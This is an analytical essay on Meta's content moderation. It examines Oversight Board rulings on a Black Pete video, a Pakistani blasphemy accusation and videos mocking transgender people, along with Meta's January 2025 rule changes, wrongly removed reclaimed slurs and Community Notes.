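A large number of reports is stronger evidence that a post breaks a rule when permitted posts rarely attract as many. Suppose that one post in twenty breaks a rule, and that violating posts are ten times as likely as permitted ones to draw 300 reports. A post with 300 reports then has about a one-in-three chance of breaking a rule, which justifies reviewing it soon but not removing it automatically. If organised groups make permitted posts by unpopular people just as likely as violating ones to draw 300 reports, then 300 reports on a post by one of those people no longer raise the chance of a violation above one in twenty.

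The reasons people give in their reports can be more useful than the number of reports. Of the 397 reports about the cartoon, 362 were for hate speech, and the Oversight Board treated the reports and comments as evidence that viewers had recognised the rats as Serbs. But members of an organised group can all choose the same category, so a reviewer would still need to check the claim against the video.

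A low number of reports is even harder to interpret. A post may draw few reports because it is harmless, because few people have seen it, or because the people who saw it enjoyed it. In the case of the impersonated woman, there were few reports because the person with most reason to complain had left Instagram.

Meta's system also relied on how many times reviewers had cleared the cartoon. The later decisions added little to the first, because all 40 came from people applying the same instructions. Meta now plans to use more advanced AI to enforce its rules, and expects it to pick up regional code words and slang, as the Oversight Board noted in the impersonation case. Such a system might well recognise the tractor, but if Meta instructed it to remove only explicit comparisons, it would probably clear the cartoon as the reviewers did, and repeating the review 40 times would not help.

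## Majority custom and majority faith: Black Pete in the Netherlands, blasphemy in Pakistan

In December 2020 a Facebook user in the Netherlands reported a family's holiday video showing Black Pete, a custom that much of the country enjoyed and many Black people found degrading. Facebook removed the video under a rule that most Dutch people opposed. Early in 2024 Meta removed an Instagram post that accused a Pakistani politician of blasphemy. Users had reported the post 15 times and shared it more than 14,000 times, and it put the politician at risk from people prepared to kill in the name of the majority's religion. The Oversight Board upheld both removals.

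### A child meets Black Pete

On 5 December, Dutch children receive presents from Sinterklaas, a legendary bishop whose helpers are all called Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete. People playing Pete have traditionally painted their faces black and their lips red, and worn Afro wigs and the costume of a seventeenth-century page. Many parents tell their children that Pete is black from climbing down chimneys. Mesman, Janssen and van Rosmalen (2016) point out in *Black Pete through the Eyes of Dutch Children* that soot doesn't explain the hair, the lips or the clean clothes.

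The Oversight Board's *Depiction of Zwarte Piet* describes the 17-second video. A young child shakes hands with Sinterklaas and one of two Petes. The other Pete puts a hat on the child's head and says, "You'll be looking like an actual Pete!" Everyone in the video appears to be white. The caption included the words "happy child!" The post had fewer than 1,000 views, and nobody shared it.

Facebook had banned "caricatures of Black people in the form of blackface" that August. According to NL Times' *Facebook, Instagram ban images of blackface Zwarte Piet, Jewish stereotypes* (2020), the company said blackface represented a "continuous history of dehumanization and denied civil rights". Under the rule, blackface counted as an attack whatever the user intended, unless the user was condemning it or raising awareness. In November Facebook released a video in Dutch explaining how the rule affected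 Black Pete.

The user asked the Board to restore the video, saying they had posted it for their child, who liked it. They argued that "the color does not matter" because Pete is important to children. The Board did not doubt the user's sincerity, and it accepted that posting about the festival could count as taking part in cultural life, which is a human right. But Facebook's rule made no exception for sincerity or tradition.

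Facebook had told the user only that the post broke its hate speech standard, without mentioning blackface. In Meta's *Case on depiction of Zwarte Piet* (2021), the company promised to publish its reasons for the ban, and did so that June. It had also begun telling people which type of hate speech a classifier had found, but only on Facebook in English. Even there, someone who posted blackface would learn that the post was "dehumanizing" but not that the face paint was the problem. Meta explained that it often automates enforcement for a whole policy area because accurate systems for each line of a policy are difficult to build.

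### What Dutch people wanted

A Dutch current affairs programme polled 28,825 members of its opinion panel about a month before the family posted its video (Lubbe, 2020, *Sinterklaas in coronatijd*). Of these, 55 per cent did not want Pete's appearance to change and 34 per cent did, while 78 per cent said he was not a racist phenomenon. Sixty-eight per cent thought Facebook's ban was a bad thing, and 21 per cent thought it was a good thing. At least 13 per cent therefore disliked the ban without wanting to keep Pete's appearance unchanged.

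Another poll from the same season found only 39 per cent in favour of keeping him black, and DutchNews' *Support drops for blackface Piet* (2020) reported the two figures together. The results differ largely because the polls offered different answers. The second pollster, I&O Research, let people choose a mixture of black, soot-smudged and coloured Petes, and 21 per cent did so (Driessen and van der Schelde, *Nederland over (Zwarte) Piet*, 2022). Lubbe's panel also answered a separate question about which Petes they would most like to see at a parade, and 37 per cent chose only black ones, while 24 per cent chose black and soot-smudged ones together. So in both polls about 60 per cent wanted at least some black Petes, but fewer than 40 per cent wanted only black ones.

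Opinion has shifted considerably since then, though the three longest poll series use different questions. The most recent is in *Kanteling in pietendebat*, by the news programme Hart van Nederland, which polled 2,224 people in October 2026.

| Year | Against changing his appearance (EenVandaag) | "Must stay black" (Driessen and van der Schelde) | Prefer black to soot-smudged (Hart van Nederland) |
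|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 89% | | |
| 2016 | | 65% | |
| 2018 | | 50% | |
| 2020 | 55% | 39% | |
| 2021 | 56% | 38% | |
| 2022 | | 33% | |
| 2023 | | | 62% |
| 2025 | | | 64% |
| 2026 | | | 72% |

The apparent doubling of support for the black Pete between 2022 and 2026 overstates the change, because the last series makes people choose between two versions and offers no mixture. But the question in that series has stayed the same, so the recent rise is probably real. By then the black Pete had almost vanished from shops and television. Metro's *Stelling van de dag* (2026) reports that the department store De Bijenkorf had just replaced its climbing Petes with climbing teddy bears. Most people apparently tolerate the change, since 64 per cent still found the soot-smudged Pete acceptable.

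Mesman and colleagues put the Black minority at about 4 per cent of the Dutch population, too few to win a vote on Pete without support from others. Driessen and van der Schelde's 2022 sample included 104 people of Surinamese or Antillean descent, not all of whom would have been Black. A quarter of them wanted Pete to stay black, about half wanted a different look and 17 per cent wanted to abolish him. Among respondents of all backgrounds, 36 per cent agreed that it was reason enough to change Pete if dark-skinned Dutch people felt discriminated against, and 44 per cent disagreed.

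Jerry Afriyie, who led the campaign group Kick Out Zwarte Piet until it disbanded in 2025, was not worried by the latest polls. He said in Hart van Nederland's *Zwarte Piet nauwelijks meer te zien, maar naam blijft populair onder Nederlanders* that the real question was whether a majority was "tolerant enough" to consider people who experience discrimination. That still makes the outcome depend on the majority's goodwill, whereas a right to equal treatment would have to protect Black children even if most people were not tolerant.

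### How harmless posts could add up to harm

The Board majority began with findings by United Nations bodies that Black Pete was a degrading stereotype, which many people of African descent experienced as a vestige of slavery. It then cited the Dutch Ombudsman for Children, who had found that portrayals of Pete could contribute to "bullying, exclusion and discrimination against Black children". Other reports about the festival described Black children who felt unsafe at home and were afraid to go to school, and violence against peaceful protesters. The majority did not claim that this video had hurt anyone by itself.

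The Board majority argued that allowing such images to accumulate on Facebook would make discrimination and violence seem more tolerable and would damage Black people's health and self-esteem. It thought labels or warning screens would not prevent this. It also thought reviewers could not reliably judge the intention behind every video, so Facebook needed a general rule. On this view, the rule had to cover the family's video even though that video would harm nobody by itself.

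The Board minority thought the evidence did not show "in precise terms" how this post was linked to the harm. The child in the video was being encouraged to identify with Pete, which the minority thought could be a positive experience. They also worried that cumulative harm would be hard to distinguish from offence, which is not a legitimate reason to restrict speech under the human rights test. They feared that Facebook might distort or even replace a debate within Dutch society.

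Substantial evidence showed that Pete hurt Black children, but most of the evidence the decision describes concerns the festival itself. The Board majority also had to connect the harm to pictures on Facebook. It cited several academic works as evidence of a "causal connection" between portrayals of Pete and harm, but one of them, the study by Mesman and colleagues, does not establish one. The researchers asked 201 children aged five to seven, most of them white, to sort pictures of Petes, clowns, black people and white people into two piles. Thirty-five per cent of the children grouped Petes with clowns, and 11 per cent grouped Petes with black people. The children gave Pete an average of 6.5 out of eight positive labels, and gave the black person the fewest of the four figures.

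That last result is troubling, but the study had no comparison group of children who had grown up without Pete, so it can't show whether he caused it. It also didn't measure bullying or the effect of seeing Pete online.

However, the Board minority asked for the wrong kind of proof. If harm accumulates across posts, no single post will have a measurable effect, and a company that required proof of one could never act. The evidence has to cover the posts as a whole, showing how many of these images people saw, how the images affected them, and how much a ban reduced both. Facebook could have counted views of blackface before and after August 2020, but the Board's decision reports no such figures.

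### What could limit the argument

Without limits, this reasoning could justify removing almost any speech. A government could say that each joke about a prophet is harmless but thousands of them reduce respect for believers.

The Board majority did set some limits. It called the history of discrimination against Black people in the Netherlands, and Pete's connection with it, "crucial" to the decision. It relied on the exceptions for posts that condemn blackface or are newsworthy, and gave weight to the fact that the family could still post a Pete without blackface. It acknowledged that international law would not let a state prohibit this video, but said companies may go further than states if they explain why in advance.

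The freedom to post a different Pete is the most useful of these limits, because Facebook restricted only the costume and left the family free to celebrate online. Local history limits the argument less than it seems to, because Facebook's rule applied everywhere and did not require reviewers to consider the history of the country a post came from. The distinction between companies and states may not reassure a user either, since the company can remove speech that the government would have to tolerate.

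At least three more conditions seem necessary. First, the harm should come from how other people treat the group depicted, not merely from how upset viewers are. Otherwise a larger or angrier audience would automatically have a better case for removal. The Board majority had this distinction in mind when it said there was evidence of "objective harm".

Second, if the harm is added up across many videos, the losses from banning them must be added up too. It would be unfair to weigh the effect of 10,000 videos against the disappointment of one family, because a ban disappoints 10,000 families. In this case each loss was small, as the parents could send the video to relatives privately. The Board majority also noted that the post was not political speech. That is true of what the family said, although by 2020 Pete's face was a political issue and showing it could look like taking a side.

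Third, the company should try reducing the number of people who see the posts. If the damage depends on repeated exposure, keeping blackface out of recommendations would reduce it directly while still letting friends see this video. The Board majority rejected this option in one sentence, without giving evidence. The majority may have been right, since a Black child could be among those friends, but this was the central question about necessity and deserved more attention.

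The Oversight Board later quoted the argument in its ruling on the Knin cartoon. The argument mattered less there, because a video comparing Serbs to rats was an attack even if nobody posted another like it.

### An accusation before an election

At the end of January 2024, an Instagram user posted six seconds of a speech by a candidate in Pakistan's February elections. The candidate praised a former prime minister from his own party with the words "the person after God is Nawaz Sharif". Text over the clip accused the candidate of "crossing all limits of kufr", or unbelief. According to the Oversight Board's *Pakistan Political Candidate Accused of Blasphemy*, many posts echoed the accusation.

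Pakistan's penal code punishes defiling the Quran, making derogatory remarks about the Prophet Muhammad and deliberately outraging religious feelings. The Clooney Foundation for Justice (2024) reports that police can make arrests without a warrant under nearly all of these provisions, and that the provisions on offences against Islam carry heavier sentences than those that protect every religion. In March 2024 a court sentenced a 22-year-old student to death for images he had allegedly sent on WhatsApp.

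Some of the accused never reach a court. In February 2023 a mob took a Muslim man from police custody and beat him to death over damaged pages of the Quran. In May 2024 a mob fatally injured an elderly Christian, and 2,500 people later rallied in support of the killing. In June 2024, while the Board was considering this case, hundreds of people killed a tourist in much the same way as the man in 2023. In the month of the election, police rescued a woman from a crowd that had mistaken the print on her dress for Quranic verses.

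High office gives critics of the blasphemy laws little protection. In 2011 a bodyguard killed Salman Taseer, the governor of Punjab, who had called for the laws' repeal. Protesters later built a shrine around the bodyguard's grave. That same year, unknown attackers killed Shahbaz Bhatti, a federal minister who had also criticized the laws. Religious protesters can also put pressure on judges. After months of demonstrations, the supreme court agreed in August 2024 to remove parts of a ruling that had granted bail to a blasphemy suspect, according to Arab News' *Religious group calls off protests* (2024).

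### A removal the published rule did not cover

Human reviewers considered the first six reports about the post and found no violation. Meta's system then closed the other nine automatically. Five days after the user posted the clip, a separate system that looks for posts likely to go viral sent it to Meta's policy experts, who removed it. By then it had 48,000 views.

Meta removed the post under a rule against "outing", which prohibited exposing the identity of anyone alleged to belong to an "outing-risk group". Since 2017 Meta had counted people accused of blasphemy in Pakistan as such a group in its internal guidance, whether or not the accusation was true, but the published rule did not mention them. Outing usually means revealing something private, such as sexual orientation, whereas this candidate was speaking in public during a campaign. The Board added that the rule's Urdu translation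 was especially unclear.

The Board therefore found that the post did not break the rule as published. It upheld the removal anyway, reasoning that the wider policy aimed to prevent offline harm and that accusing the candidate in these circumstances "facilitated" such harm. All the members agreed that the post should come down, but a minority preferred to rely on the "spirit of the policy", an exception for cases that Meta's specific rules fail to cover. The minority wanted Meta to use this exception very rarely and to record each use, so that it could find and fix the gaps. The minority's approach is more candid, because relying on the exception means admitting that Meta had no published rule against this post.

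To decide whether removal was necessary, the Board applied the six Rabat factors it had used in Donald Trump's case. The user had few followers and no authority, but the post had still reached tens of thousands of people. The Board thought harm was likely and imminent because of what had happened to others accused of blasphemy. It mentioned no threat against this candidate and did not estimate how many accusations lead to violence. Taseer and Bhatti had opposed the blasphemy laws, which is more provocative than flattering a party leader. Still, even a small probability of death may be enough to justify removing one post.

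### What the removal cost

The user had a legitimate point. Voters may well want to know that a candidate ranks his party's leader just after God, and a religious objection to that is also a political one. Meta said it would have left the clip up if the user had not added the text, so the user could have posted it without comment or criticised the remark in other words. Since the user gave the Board no statement, it is hard to know whether they wanted the candidate punished or were expressing disgust in religious terms.

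The greater harm may come from removing similar posts. The Oversight Board found people sharing the clip to defend the candidate, and a 60-second version that put his remark in context had about 100,000 views. A reviewer or classifier that removed every post about him containing "kufr" would delete posts defending him along with those accusing him. The Board warned Meta about this, particularly because Pakistan's government already restricts political speech.

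Meta removed the accusation that might have directed violence at the candidate, but was willing to leave up his own words. Giving in to the mobs would have meant removing those words because they angered people. The company's wider record in Pakistan is less consistent. In the second half of 2023, it restricted access there to more than 2,500 posts that the telecommunications regulator had reported as illegal, some of them for blasphemy. Meta may therefore protect a Pakistani who mocks religion from an accuser and still block the post there at the government's request.

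The Board asked Meta to state publicly that users must not accuse identifiable people of blasphemy where this is dangerous, and suggested making this a separate rule from the one on outing. Meta (2024) promised to add blasphemy accusations as an example within the outing rule, and to give reviewers extra training with a final assessment.

### Two removals against local feeling

In the Dutch case, Facebook's rule was clear and the company had explained it in Dutch before the festival, but there was little evidence that removing such videos would protect anyone. In the Pakistani case, the rule was obscure even to Meta's own reviewers, but a named candidate faced a well-documented danger days before an election. The Pakistani removal is easier to defend, because losing a post does less lasting harm than a mob might have done to the candidate. The Dutch removal applied Facebook's rule fairly,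 but the Board majority did not show that the rule had to cover a video with so few viewers.

Neither decision cites an opinion poll. The Board received 22 public comments on Black Pete, seven from Europe and 15 from the United States and Canada. It received three on the Pakistani case, only one of them from Central and South Asia. It also commissioned outside research for both cases.

In the Dutch decision, the Board acknowledged that many people enjoyed the tradition "without apparent racist intent" and noted that a growing number of national actors had turned away from blackface. It did not mention that more than three times as many people in Lubbe's poll disliked Facebook's ban as liked it. That figure was relevant to the Board minority's fear that a company was overriding a national debate, though it could not show whether Pete harmed Black children. A good survey asking Black families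 what happened to their children during the festival and what they saw on Facebook would have been more useful to both sides.

In the Pakistani decision, the Board closely examined public hostility as evidence of danger. The crowds it described were mobilised groups of hundreds or a few thousand, whose actions don't show what most Pakistanis think about killing people accused of blasphemy. Even if a poll had found that nine out of ten Pakistanis condemned such killings, the accused person would still have been in danger, because one person can carry out a killing, as Salman Taseer's bodyguard did.

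## Two videos about transgender people and Meta's rules of January 2025

In 2024 Meta left up two videos that mocked transgender people in the United States, one filmed in a university bathroom and the other at a school-age athletics championship. While the Oversight Board was considering appeals against those decisions, Meta loosened its rules on hate speech, and Mark Zuckerberg said that the old restrictions were out of touch with mainstream opinion. He and some members of the public invoked majority opinion, though nobody had held a vote or organised a petition.

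### The posts and Meta's reasons for keeping them

In the Facebook video, a woman films herself asking a transgender woman why she is using the women's bathroom. She says she pays "a lot of money to be safe in the bathroom". The other woman answers that she is a "trans girl" and that safety there is important to her too. Viewers can identify the transgender woman. In the caption, the user who posted the video calls her a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and asks why "this" is tolerated.

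The Instagram video shows a transgender girl under 18 winning a race at a girls' state championship while some spectators disapprove. The caption names her and calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". According to The Advocate, an American LGBTQ magazine, both posts gained attention after Chaya Raichik, who runs the account Libs of TikTok, shared them.

| | Bathroom video | Race video |
|---|---|---|
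| Views | about 43,000 | about 140,000 |
| Users who reported it | 9 | 1 |
| Views per report | about 4,800 | about 140,000 |

These complaint rates are very low, even compared with the Croatian cartoon about rats, which drew one report for every 960 views. An account's followers mostly share its opinions, so the figures are weak evidence of what other users would have thought. For each video, one person who had reported it appealed to the Oversight Board. Neither of these people appears in the videos.

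Meta considered whether the posts called for excluding transgender people, which its hate speech rule prohibited. Meta allows attacks on ideas, and it decided that the posts might be criticising a policy, such as letting transgender women use women's bathrooms. It also decided that calling a transgender woman male did not amount to denying that transgender people exist.

Meta's first public explanation focused on calls for exclusion. An article at Tech Policy Press pointed out that the explanation omitted a more relevant rule, the bullying policy's ban on "claims about" a person's gender identity. Meta later confirmed to the Board that this rule covers misgendering (referring to someone as a gender other than the one they identify with), but said it protected neither person in these circumstances. Meta added that it would have kept both posts up as newsworthy even if they had broken its rules.

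### What changed on 7 January 2025

Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and rewrote several parts that bear on these posts.

| Type of statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A protected group does not or should not exist | Prohibited | Rule deleted |
| Transgender girls should be kept out of girls' sports | Allowed under unpublished guidance | Allowed under the published rule |
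| Transgender women should be kept out of women's bathrooms | Allowed only after escalation | Allowed by all reviewers |
| People are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation | Prohibited | Allowed |

The change on sports mostly made public what reviewers were already doing. Anyone reading the old public rule would have thought Meta prohibited such statements, since the only exception it mentioned was for health and support groups. The Board majority welcomed the greater openness. Tech Policy Press' *Meta’s Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass* called the existence of the hidden exceptions "a disturbing fact". Both reactions are fair, because users cannot object to exceptions that Meta does not publish.

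Zuckerberg announced the changes in a video, along with the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States. He said the company had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship", and that the recent elections felt like "a cultural tipping point" towards putting speech first, as Fortune (2025) reported. In the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, he promised to remove restrictions on subjects like immigration and gender that were "just out of touch with mainstream discourse". Meta also cut back its automated searches for less severe violations and relied more on users to find them.

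The Oversight Board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily", outside its regular procedure, and had published nothing about whether it had first assessed their effects on human rights. Under the United Nations principles it has endorsed, Meta should make such an assessment before any significant change. Meta answered in June 2025 that it had assessed the risks beforehand and had considered safeguards such as its other policies and user reports. But a user report can't get a post removed if the rules now allow it. Without seeing the assessment, outsiders can't tell whether Meta had considered that problem.

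### A majority, a government or a principle?

Zuckerberg's words are the best evidence that Meta was deferring to a majority. He cited an election and "mainstream discourse", and he presented the old rules as ones most people had moved away from. But Meta couldn't learn from a presidential election what voters think about calling gay people mentally ill. US voters were also the wrong group to rely on for a global rule. About 95 per cent of Meta's users live outside the United States, according to the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. Meta could have asked them through its Community Forums, but none of the forums dealt with these rules.

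The argument that Meta was deferring to a government rests mainly on timing. Meta announced the changes less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. Newsweek's *Facebook Embraces Donald Trump* (2025) included the argument that there was "a real opportunity here, with President Trump coming into office", for the company to return to its values of free expression. The Benton Institute's *Zuckerberg reassures Meta staff about company values after dramatic policy shifts* (2025) reports that, at a staff meeting after the announcement, Zuckerberg spoke of "resetting our relationship with governments" in 2025 but insisted that the company was not giving up its values. Meta also settled Trump's lawsuit over his suspension that year. This evidence does not show that anyone in government asked for the new wording.

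Free-speech organisations had wanted some of these changes for reasons of their own. FIRE, an American free-expression group, said the changes closely followed the recommendations in its 2024 report on social media. EFF said it generally supported moves towards freer expression whatever the political motive, and was encouraged that Meta had admitted how many mistakes its automated systems made. It hoped Meta would apply the looser rules uniformly, "and not just to hot-button U.S. political topics".

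Meta's new rule on insults does not follow a general principle. A company that thought people should be free to call others mentally ill would allow them to say it about members of any group. Meta made the exception only for gender and sexual orientation, and justified it by citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". The cut in automated searches was more plausibly based on principle, since it applied to many kinds of post.

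The specific wording therefore looks like a response to American politics. Zuckerberg may have wanted to please the incoming government, or he may have agreed with it and found it safer to say so. Internal drafts from before the election would help separate these explanations. Either way, there is little sign that Meta tried to find out what most of its users wanted.

### The ruling of April 2025

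All members of the Oversight Board agreed that neither post broke the new Hateful Conduct policy, and that people must be able to debate policies on transgender people's rights, even offensively. They disagreed about whether the posts had broken the old policy, and whether human rights standards required Meta to remove them regardless of its policy.

Under the old policy, the Board majority read the captions narrowly. In its view, saying that a particular person "thinks" she is a girl may be rude, but it does not claim that nobody is transgender. The woman filming asked "Do you think that's OK?" but did not tell the other woman to leave, and the race video did not call for the winner's disqualification. The minority thought the captions dismissed every transgender identity as a delusion and were obviously meant to exclude transgender women and girls. It cited the Polish post about the flag-coloured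 curtain, in which the Board had recognised an implied attack.

The Board majority then asked whether removing the posts was necessary, using the six Rabat factors it had applied to Trump. It accepted that transgender people face discrimination and violence in the United States, and that the account's owner was influential and known for spreading harsh anti-transgender sentiment. But the owner had no formal authority over followers, and the majority found no explicit or implied call for violence or discrimination. It added that international principles on non-discrimination do not prohibit dividing bathrooms or sports by biological sex, so arguing for such divisions could not by itself be incitement.

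The majority also worried that people would stay silent for fear of having their opinions labelled as hatred. On this point it quoted The Future of Free Speech (2024), a think tank that had supported Meta's decision in a public comment. The majority also argued that removing prejudiced posts drives their authors to other platforms, where they mix mostly with people who agree with them. It gave no evidence for this, and the argument is too broad, since it would apply equally to the slurs that Meta still removes.

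The Board minority believed the two posts met the threshold for incitement to discrimination. It cited figures showing that transgender people were four times as likely as others to suffer violent crime, and that bias against LGBTQIA+ people motivated more than a fifth of American hate crimes in 2023. GLAAD had counted at least 447 incidents against transgender and non-binary people in 2024. The minority also reported that the posts had drawn hundreds of hateful comments, and that the Board's research linked the account's creator to several instances of harassment and threats.

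The information about the account is more useful than the national figures, which show that transgender people are in danger but not what these posts added to that danger. If threats had repeatedly followed when this account singled someone out, Meta would have had good reason to expect them again. The ruling gives no details of how often that happened or how soon after a post. The minority called the link with violence "undeniable" and said that waiting until violence was imminent would be too late. That is a reasonable objection to the legal test, but the minority still concluded that the posts contributed to an "imminent risk".

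In the Black Pete ruling, the Board majority had accepted that individually harmless images could do damage by accumulating. In this case, by contrast, the majority looked for harm from two particular posts and did not find enough. Some of its members reconciled the rulings by saying that human rights standards give Meta discretion. Meta could prohibit misgendering, as it had prohibited blackface, if the rule was clear and fairly applied, but it did not have to. This position is consistent, but it lets Meta's management decide how much protection a minority gets on such questions, and reduce that protection without the Board being able to object to the result.

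### Who has to complain

Meta's policy on bullying did not change in January. Its rule against misgendering a particular person depends on who that person is and, in one case, on who reports the post.

| Person targeted | Does the rule protect them? |
|---|---|
| Private adult | Only if they report the post themselves |
| Private minor aged 13 to 17 | Yes, whoever reports it |
| Minor who is an involuntary public figure | Yes, whoever reports it |
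| Minor who is a voluntary public figure | No |
| Adult public figure | No |

The woman in the bathroom was a private adult and had not reported the video. Nine other people had reported it, but their reports could not activate the rule. Meta told the Oversight Board that a report from her would have made the post a violation, and the Board agreed unanimously that the rule could not be applied without one.

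Meta requires self-reporting because a stranger may not know whether a remark is abuse or a joke between friends. Letting other people complain would also help those who want to silence lawful posts. These reasons are good when the context is friendly or unclear, but weaker when somebody films a stranger in a bathroom and the stranger objects on camera. Self-reporting also depends on the target knowing about the post and being willing to look at it, possibly again for each copy.

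The Board upheld the requirement but was concerned about the burden, and recommended letting users authorise other accounts to report for them. It also asked Meta to ensure that the target's own report isn't lost when the system merges reports. If the woman had reported the video herself, an ordinary reviewer should have removed it, but Meta says its specialists would have kept it up as newsworthy if the case had then reached them.

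The Board minority also thought the setting mattered. It regarded confronting a transgender woman in a bathroom as harassment and an invasion of privacy. Meta said it removes footage showing an identifiable person in a private setting without consent only if the video breaks another rule.

### Is a teenage athlete a public figure?

The girl in the race video would have had the rule's full protection if Meta had not classed her as a voluntary public figure. Under its guidance, athletes become public figures once a specified number of news articles mention them. Minors lose protection only if they have also "engaged with their fame". Meta decided she had done this because she had spoken to a school newspaper the year before about her transition.

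The whole Board rejected that reasoning, but a majority reached the same result another way. It said she had chosen to compete in a state championship, with large crowds and press coverage, when the media had already taken an interest in her. In the majority's view, respecting an older teenager's ability to make her own decisions meant accepting that she could expect critical comments about her sex.

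The Board minority replied that competing in a race is not the same as seeking attention. The press was interested mainly because she was transgender, which she could not control. Under the majority's reasoning, she could either give up her sport or put up with the abuse, which the minority called "circular cruelty".

The minority has the better argument. Meta's test is whether a child has engaged with her fame, but the majority considered whether this girl could have foreseen hers. Most girls who win a state race probably don't attract enough articles to become public figures. If she attracted enough because she was transgender, then the same characteristic exposed her to abuse and deprived her of the rule's protection. The majority was right that people need to be able to discuss her victory, because whether the race was fair is a matter of public interest, but they could do that without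 the caption's description of her.

### What most people think and whom a post may target

The Oversight Board received 658 public comments, 422 of them from the United States and Canada, 174 from Europe and only one from sub-Saharan Africa. The comment period closed in September 2024, so nobody was responding to the January changes, but several people made an argument much like Zuckerberg's. On one page of the Board's comments portal, commenters from Britain and Australia described gender identity as a belief that most people don't hold. The host of an Australian podcast said that Meta had been "out of touch with public sentiment" for years and cited "various opinion polls" in which around 80 per cent of people did not share "the values of the transgender movement".

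She did not name the polls, so it is hard to know what respondents were asked. Someone might oppose transgender girls competing in girls' races, support laws against firing people for being transgender, and address a transgender colleague as she wishes. Combining such answers into support for or opposition to a movement hides these differences. Opponents of the posts also appealed to numbers, arguing that transgender people need protection because they are a small minority.

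If the figure of 80 per cent is right and concerns sport, it would be a strong reason to let people argue for sex-based categories on Facebook, because a rule that silenced most people on a question before legislatures would be hard to defend. People who disagree should have the same freedom. But the popularity of an opinion doesn't settle whether someone may express it by showing the face of a student who isn't a public figure or by mocking a girl by name. Those posts would be no more harmful to their targets if only 20 per cent of people agreed with them.

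Meta's own rules partly reflect this. The Hateful Conduct policy deals with groups and leaves room for argument about bathrooms and sport, while the bullying policy protects individuals. The newsworthiness exception weakens that distinction, because it allows posts that target someone who has become an example in a debate, on the grounds that the debate is important. The Board majority mentioned keeping such posts out of recommendations or limiting sharing. Requiring the poster of the bathroom video to blur the student's face would have been a more precise remedy, and the woman who filmed it could still have made her argument about bathrooms.

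In response to the ruling, GLAAD said that LGBTQ+ lives are "not a matter of 'public debate'", as PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) reported. This is a persuasive objection to treating an individual as a topic, but it doesn't show that people should be barred from disputing the rules of a sport. GLAAD's dissatisfaction predates the January changes. It had given Facebook and Instagram failing grades for LGBTQ safety in 2024, with lower scores than in 2023, according to The 19th (2025).

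### Meta's response

Meta had already left both posts up, so the ruling did not require it to act. Besides its two recommendations on reporting, the Board asked Meta to study and reduce the effects of the January changes on LGBTQIA+ people, and to report on its progress every six months. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy because the word implies that being transgender is an ideology, and suggested "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation" as a neutral alternative.

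In June 2025 Meta said it was "assessing feasibility" of all four recommendations. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reported this as a refusal, which slightly overstated Meta's position. By March 2026, however, Meta was still assessing three of them. It had upgraded the fourth, on merged reports, to "implementing in part", but described only "discovery work" to find out what was possible.

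Meta defends the disputed word by arguing that clear rules sometimes have to include language that offends people. That is true of a list of prohibited slurs, but the Board's replacement is at least as clear. Changing a few words on a web page also doesn't normally take a year of feasibility work. GLAAD accused the company of "blatantly ignoring the recommendations of its own advisors" in The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board’s warning*, which also reports that GLAAD found users encountering more anti-LGBTQ+ content after the changes. GLAAD campaigns against the rules it was studying, so independent data would be valuable, and the Board's first recommendation would have produced some.

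Meta has made one change that could help teenagers. It gives priority to Instagram posts reported by American middle and high schools that take part in a programme. But where a rule requires the target to complain, a report from the school still doesn't meet that requirement.

### Wrongly removed slurs

Zuckerberg justified the January 2025 changes partly as a way to make fewer mistakes. In 2026 the Oversight Board published decisions on six posts that Meta had wrongly removed under the Hateful Conduct policy. All six were posted after Zuckerberg gave this justification.

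The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, of 28 April, concerned nine images that a Brazilian woman posted on Instagram in September 2025. In them she honoured lesbians of older generations and criticised the habit of describing their long relationships as "very close friendships". Two of the images included "sapatão", a slur for lesbians that she said women like her had reclaimed, but Meta removed a different image that contained no slur.

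The other five posts, in the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), of 16 June, came from five countries:

- **Greece.** A drag performer used a slur for gay men to describe their own walk, dress and behaviour.
- **Germany.** A Turkish speaker in Berlin used a similar word about themselves.
- **Ecuador.** A user affectionately called a friend "cholo", a word that people have also used to demean indigenous and mixed-race Ecuadorians.
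- **United States.** A white rapper answered a Black rapper's repeated use of a racial slur by substituting "cracker".
- **India.** A history video told the story of Udaiya Chamar, who fought British rule and whose name includes a caste term that some use as an insult and many Dalits have reclaimed.

Meta's policy allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, if the intention is clear. Meta restored all six posts after the Board asked about them.

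A word's most common meaning can mislead a moderator. Suppose that nine out of ten posts containing a slur are hostile. A system that removes every post with the word would be right 90 per cent of the time, but it would also delete everything that members of the group say about themselves using the word. All the false positives would be posts by the people the rule is supposed to protect. To detect this, Meta would need to measure accuracy separately for posts by the group concerned, or at least for posts that use the word positively.

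Six posts are too few to show whether such errors have become more common. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to publish accuracy audits that people could compare across languages. Meta first said it would do this in part, by sharing global accuracy data with the Board confidentially. It later postponed the assessment because it was changing its enforcement to rely more on user reports. It has since launched a new way of measuring accuracy, but had shared no results by the time of the June decision. Four of the five posts in that decision were in languages other than English.

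Meta could also fix some of the causes without waiting for data. In an earlier case from Argentina, the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation* found that moderators had seen only one image from a political poem that spanned several images. The Board recommended showing them the whole post, and in March 2026 Meta was still considering it. Users can now explain in an appeal why an exception applies to them, but Meta had not decided whether to prioritize these appeals for human review.

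## Community Notes: requiring agreement between opposed groups

When Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, it also announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States. Users would instead correct misleading posts through Community Notes, a system Meta adapted from X. Other users rate each note, and the companies show it when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Meta tells users in *Community Notes* that publication "does not rely on majority rule".

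### From draft to published note

To join Meta's programme, people must be over 18 and have an account more than six months old with no serious violations. Meta admits them gradually and at random from a waiting list. Once admitted, they can write a note of up to 500 characters, with a link to a source, about almost any public post except an advertisement. Other contributors then rate the note "helpful" or "not helpful" without seeing who wrote it. A contributor's ratings count only after she has made ten. X's programme works in much the same way but has a third option, "somewhat helpful".

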